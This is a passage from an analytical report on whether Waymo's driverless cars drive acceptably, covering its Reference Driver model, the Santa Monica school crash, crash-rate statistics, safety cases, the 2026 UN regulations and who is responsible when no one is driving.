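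Next, the model generates many possible futures for the other vehicle and gives a lower probability to those in which the vehicle breaks a norm. It initially assumes that an oncoming car will stay in its lane. Without this assumption, the self-driving car would brake for every car that could physically swerve across the road. Once the other car starts to break a norm, the model gives more weight to futures in which that car keeps breaking it.

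At each step, the model scores how badly its current plan seems likely to turn out and adds that score to a running total. It keeps the plan until the total reaches a threshold, then searches for a new one. A conflict that looks twice as bad therefore triggers a new plan in about half the time. The search covers only a limited number of options because people under pressure can't consider everything. If the new plan is to brake, the simulated driver needs another 0.2 seconds to move a foot from the accelerator to the brake.

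In one simulation of these delays, the driver was following another car at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 1.5 seconds behind it, when that car braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to react and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, so it began to slow down after 1.4 seconds.

### How closely does it match people?

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three kinds of two-vehicle conflict. They adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit the first two and left them unchanged for the third.

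| Conflict | Use | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in front brakes hard | Fitting | Published studies of braking | Slower responses at longer gaps and harder braking in more urgent cases, as in people |
| Oncoming car crosses into the lane | Fitting | 21 or 22 drivers per version, simulator in Leeds, England | Similar choices of direction and similar collisions, but steering at least half a second late in one version |
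| Car turns right into the driver's path at a junction | Testing | 26 drivers per version, simulator in Guelph, Canada | Median reaction times generally within 0.2 seconds |

The third result is the most persuasive because the researchers hadn't tuned the model to it. The model also made the same kinds of mistake as people. When an oncoming car headed straight for them at a shallow angle, most of the Leeds drivers crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When it could evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6%. The researchers tested a state-of-the-art learned model of traffic on the oncoming-car conflict too, and it reproduced human behaviour poorly, probably because its training data contained few emergencies.

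The Reference Driver matches people closely enough to be a good model of human behaviour, but that doesn't establish that the behaviour is careful. Waymo's announcement describes the model as a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver". But the researchers fitted it to the experiments' participants as a group, not to the most careful among them. At the Canadian junction, a version of the model that didn't expect others to obey the rules avoided nearly every collision. That version would be too timid for ordinary traffic, but a driver who is a little more suspicious than usual at junctions might be what the law means by careful.

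Schumann and colleagues list other limits of the model that still need work. The model assumes that the other driver won't react to what the simulated driver does, and its expectations come from English-speaking countries. It has no threshold for noticing sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road ahead, and it leaves out darkness, glare and rain. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can check the results and try other settings.

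### A child outside a school

On 23 January 2026, at about 8.30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car had dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left into 24th Street. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last vehicle, walked forward and hurried across the road between that vehicle and a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) when she appeared. It braked, but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

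According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. The post adds that, based on the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Waymo didn't name the model, but it was probably NIEON. The company had described NIEON in peer-reviewed papers in 2022 and presents it as an always attentive driver. The Reference Driver didn't appear in a journal until five months after the crash, and its published version lacks a realistic way to perceive a pedestrian crossing the road. If the model was NIEON, and Waymo used it as in the Chandler study, the simulated human arrived at 17 mph because the Waymo car did.

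The comparison then covers only the last moments. If both drivers brake as hard as NIEON does, the car has to start braking only about a quarter of a second before the human to explain the difference between 6 and 14 mph. The lower speed is a real benefit because a child is much less likely to be seriously injured at 6 mph.

### Was 17 mph careful?

NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation five days after the crash to examine a different question, whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school during drop-off. The agency noted other children nearby, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. These were all signs that a child might step out, and they were there before this child did.

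A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. I assume the modelled human takes one second to react, since Waymo's post gives no figure, and then brakes like NIEON. If that driver approached at 17 mph and hit the girl at 14 mph, she must have appeared about 9.7 metres ahead. The table keeps that distance and changes only the approach speed.

| Approach speed | Speed at contact |
|---|---|
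| 25 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | About 7 mph |
| 14 mph | Stops just short |

An attentive driver who slowed down by 3 mph would therefore have avoided her without reacting as fast as a machine. The Waymo car would also have stopped before reaching her if it had been travelling at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more distance (17² − 6² = 253) than stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225). She had come from the car's left and crossed most of its path, so a car that arrived slightly later might also have missed her.

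The top row supports Waymo. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, and an attentive driver travelling at that speed would have hit her before starting to brake. The car was going well below the limit, and many human drivers might not have been.

The limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. This is possible but unproven, because a car leaving the slower zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 in that distance with gentle acceleration. The car's records should settle it. Either way, the girl was no safer 12 metres beyond the slower zone, and a careful driver wouldn't speed up beside a queue of cars outside a school just because the limit had risen.

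Koopman made much the same criticism in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). He argued that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and never needed a panic stop, or would have taken another route. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. His point about routes is less convincing because the car had just dropped someone off at the school, although it was empty when it left. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, wanted Waymo to release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

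Local opinion was divided. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* quotes Leonora Camner, a parent who campaigns for safer streets, saying that more Waymo cars and better street design would make children safer. Camner considered distracted and speeding human drivers the more persistent threat. The Teamsters, a union whose members' jobs are at stake, called on California to suspend Waymo's permit.

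Waymo's claim and Koopman's criticism can both be right. The car probably reacted better than an attentive human would have at the same speed, but a careful human might not have been travelling that fast. The British draft would require a vehicle to do well on both counts, by predicting hazards as well as responding to them in time, and to show particular consideration around children.

A reference model could in principle cover the approach as well. Waymo says the Reference Driver can represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts, and an earlier model from the same line of research covered driving past things that block the view. But the three published comparisons with people all measure responses to another vehicle's sudden move. To judge the approach in Santa Monica, researchers would need to know how careful drivers pass a school at 8:30 in the morning with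 a queue of cars on one side. Recordings could provide part of the answer, but someone would first have to decide which of the drivers were careful.

The NTSB is still determining the probable cause and intends to recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. Neither it nor NHTSA appears to have published a conclusion as of early December 2026. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intended its cars to behave in and around school zones, including at drop-off times, so the investigation may reveal what speed the company considered appropriate for 24th Street that morning.

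## Does a good crash record show that the car drives acceptably?

The Santa Monica collision was one event in hundreds of millions of driverless miles. Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its cars with the human drivers around them, which by the end of June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. They were also involved in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

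Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Its published rates imply about 182 injury crashes for its own cars and 1,023 for human drivers. For serious crashes, the figures are about 3 and 58. The comparison includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

| Area | Miles (millions) | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's | Reduction |
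|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |

Waymo has to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while police records of human driving omit most minor scrapes. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The company's researchers therefore focus on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

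The human crash rate is based on police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. It is weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. It can't be adjusted for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo car that crashes after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them. Dividing human crashes by human miles would make the Waymo car's rate look twice as high as theirs.

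Under-reporting has a larger effect on the result. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers raise the human rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction about 74%. The estimate is national and may not fit every city. The serious-injury and airbag comparisons are not adjusted this way, so they are probably slightly unfair to Waymo.

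Chance accounts for little of the difference. Assuming the human benchmark is exact, a rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injury crashes is 79% to 85%. For serious crashes, it is about 85% to 99%, based on only three crashes. The benchmark is a bigger source of doubt than chance. More than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers are in San Francisco, and without that city the overall reduction would be about 73%.

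The benchmark is also the average driver rather than a careful and competent one because, as Waymo explains, nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo did test whether Waymo had fewer claims because its vehicles were newer. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

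### What do outsiders find?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own analysis in July 2026. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the analysis compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion human miles in the same four cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

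That 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but the institute studied older software and counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, including those without injuries. In Austin, it found that Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate. Waymo's own Austin figures are much better, but they cover only injury crashes and run eighteen months longer, so both results could be correct.

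Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Analysts have also objected that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). These are reasons to doubt the exact percentage, or not to apply it to a snowy village, but neither is a reason to think that the cars crash more than people do on the roads where they operate.

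### Why do deaths take so many more miles?

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough for one to be informative. If human drivers in these cities are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the US rate, they would average 2.7 over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had none, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would match that record by luck about 7% of the time.

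If Waymo had one fatal crash, human drivers would have to be expected to have at least 5.6 over the same distance to rule out luck at the usual 95% level. That would take 560 million miles. On these figures, injury crashes are 377 times as common as fatal ones, so equally strong evidence about injuries would take 1.5 million miles. These calculations assume a very large improvement over human drivers. A fleet with only 20% fewer fatal crashes than humans would need nearly 8 billion miles to show it.

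Waymo cites its Chandler simulations, in which its software avoided every fatal crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and most of the fatal crashes that other drivers started. The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because a sober driver who kept to the speed limit would also avoid starting many fatal crashes.

### The case for judging by injuries

Traffic rules exist mainly to stop people getting hurt. Defenders of a fleet that prevents four out of five injury crashes can argue that it achieves this purpose better than human drivers do. Pedestrians and cyclists benefit at least as much as anyone else, so the cars don't appear to protect their passengers by endangering people outside.

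Restrictions on self-driving cars also lead to injuries, though nobody can identify the victims. Waymo's figures imply about three more injury crashes for every million miles driven by people instead of its cars. The company cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that compared releasing cars only slightly safer than people with waiting years for much safer ones. In its model, the earlier release prevented more harm. A regulator who suspends a fleet to express disapproval of a violation that hurt nobody may therefore be causing injuries.

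### The case against

An average can hide a dangerous fault if the fault appears only in rare situations. Suppose a fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than humans on 999 of every 1,000 miles, but ten times as many on the remaining mile, which it drives near stopped school buses. Its overall reduction would still be 79%, and nobody looking at that figure would notice the added danger to children at the bus stop.

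Waymo's figures also combine many software releases. A fault introduced by last month's update hardly affects a total accumulated over years, and the company acknowledges that dividing the data by release would reduce statistical power.

The figures are even less informative about who bears the remaining risk. Waymo's cars were involved in about seven crashes that injured pedestrians, far too few to show whether children or wheelchair users fare worse than other pedestrians. The comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records don't count uninvolved vehicles either. If a Waymo car made a cyclist swerve into the path of a lorry, the crash would not appear. In their joint report, the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart discuss the fair distribution of risk separately from how safe the vehicles should be on average.

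Some harm involves no crash. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a driverless car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March. Such incidents rarely appear in the data Waymo must report, because the federal order covers crashes. The statistics do include crashes in which another driver hits a stopped Waymo car. Rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48% and make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. The published figures don't separate crashes in which the Waymo car was hit from those in which it hit another vehicle, so they can't show whether unexpected stops are to blame.

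Finally, an injury count leaves out broken rules that happened to hurt nobody, as in the school bus and closed-lane incidents.

The defenders' argument is strongest when the choice is between keeping the fleet as it is and having no fleet. The injury figures seem to settle that choice in the fleet's favour on the roads where Waymo operates. But regulators can usually choose a narrower remedy, such as a pause during school pick-up hours or a ban on freeway driving, while the company repairs the fault, so the lives saved elsewhere don't justify leaving a known fault in place.

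### The safety case

Waymo uses internal tests and a safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. A record of past driving couldn't show that. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The developer divides that overall claim into narrower claims about particular hazards and sets a criterion that the evidence for each must meet.

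Part of a safety case for school buses might look like this (the example is invented).

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a bus that is loading children | Detection tests in rain, low sun and heavy traffic | A lorry hides the stop arm |
| It ranks staying stopped above clearing the way | Simulated encounters in which the two conflict | A new prediction method creates conflicts the tests didn't cover |
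| A remote agent can't send it past the bus by mistake | Trials with deliberately misleading video | The software accepts a single wrong "No" |

This gives a reviewer something specific to challenge, which a crash rate does not. Before the car drives near a bus, someone reading the third row could ask why one answer from Michigan is enough to make it move.

But the company that wants to release the car also writes the argument for releasing it, and is likely to look harder for supporting evidence than for flaws. A safety case also covers only hazards that somebody has thought of. Waymo says it evaluates every new release against its acceptance criteria, so the August 2025 release that caused its cars to pass school buses presumably met them. A safety case therefore needs outside reviewers, and evidence from the road that can prove it wrong.

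### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require manufacturers to submit a safety case. The forum adopted two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 covers countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also accommodates countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

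Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected the rules to take effect in roughly a month. Under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the treaty's members have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. This timing fits the January 2027 date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

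The general standard, as Connected Automated Driving summarises the January draft, is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the same draft, sets out what manufacturers must do to show this:

- run a safety management system, with internal and external audits, from development until after the vehicles are on the road;
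- define the roads, weather and traffic in which the system may operate;
- test it in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible;
- submit a safety case;
- monitor the vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities;
- record data that investigators can retrieve.

The duty to report "occurrences" could matter a great deal for failures that crash statistics miss, depending on how authorities interpret it. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on warning signs that precede crashes. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, in data covering 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Such measures could reveal a dangerous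 habit before it injures anyone. They wouldn't detect a car passing a stop arm on an empty road, so authorities would need to count broken rules as well.

### What the rules leave to judgement

The draft requires, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical thresholds for performance. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a record from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum.

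Manufacturers even partly define what counts as a competent and careful driver. Proposed guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have them explain how they determine and apply this concept. They could use a reference driver model, a list of good behaviours or both, and the guidance would not presume that any approach is better than another. This avoids locking in a poor model, but two companies could meet the same standard with quite different definitions of the driver. Much will depend on whether the approval authorities have the expertise to challenge those definitions.

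The definition of a road user is also unsettled. In May an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the interests of animals and other non-human minds, proposed including animals. Others replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours a car must handle, and asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. They agreed to return to the proposal in July.

By October the working group had a long list of problems to fix. Britain had found requirements with no matching assessment, and vice versa. It also suggested considering new rules on remote assistance, including what a car should do when expected help doesn't arrive. Japan wanted to examine end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find its cause. A safety case for such a network is hard to write because the claim that staying stopped takes priority over clearing the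 way can't be tied to an identifiable part of the software.

### How American practice differs

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. No federal standard yet covers how an automated system drives. NHTSA instead requires crash reports, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls, so it mostly acts after something has gone wrong. States add their own permits and conditions.

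The UN regulation doesn't change this automatically. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to notify the forum if it can't. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't write the text into its regulations, though the text may influence what regulators and companies regard as good evidence. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), China told the forum that it was basing a national regulation on the draft and adding more detailed provisions.

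NHTSA is updating its guidance, last published in 2017. *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* describes a plan to release the update chapter by chapter, with public comments open for a year. Possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and compliance with different states' laws, which would cover most of the ways Waymo's cars have gone wrong. But the guidance is voluntary, so a company could ignore it. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework.

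The American approach let Waymo accumulate the mileage that now supports its safety claims, and no approval process could have supplied that evidence in advance. But under this approach, the public discovers some faults by encountering them on the road. Requiring a safety case before release would not have caught all of those faults, but a regulator could have asked about school buses before the first citation.

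### Who answers when nobody is driving?

Police normally ticket the driver for a traffic violation, and the driver pays the fine and perhaps drives more carefully afterward. A robotaxi passenger has no control over whether the car runs a red light, and punishing the engineer who last changed the planning software would be arbitrary, because hundreds of people contributed to it.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle may drive itself only if an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, takes general responsibility for how it drives. If the vehicle needs a person ready to take over, that person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If it needs no such person, a licensed operator also has duties. Regulators can demand changes, impose fines, and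 suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The safety principles are still in draft, so the scheme has no record to judge it by.

California passed a law in 2024 for cases where police stop a car that has no driver to ticket. From July 2026, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice isn't a fine, but it is useful because it reaches the department that controls the company's permits. That department has already restricted a fleet by barring Waymo from freeways.

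Restricting a company's access to a type of road seems a better penalty than an ordinary fine. A few hundred dollars may change one driver's habits but matters little to a company with thousands of cars, whereas losing access gives the company a strong reason to find the cause of the problem. The company should also be responsible for its remote staff's mistakes. The agent misjudged the bus on East Oltorf Street, but Waymo decided what the agent could see and how much the car could do on the basis of a one-word answer.

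Responsibility is less clear when one company builds the vehicle, another supplies the driving software and a third runs the taxi service. In October 2026 Britain presented the UN group with a paper on approving driving systems as separate units, so that a supplier wouldn't need a new assessment for every model of car. The paper lists unclear legal responsibility and withheld information among the difficulties. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, also calls on regulators to keep responsibility and liability clear. Naming one company in advance, as the British Act does, lets an injured cyclist or a police force know whom to pursue while the companies dispute whose component failed.
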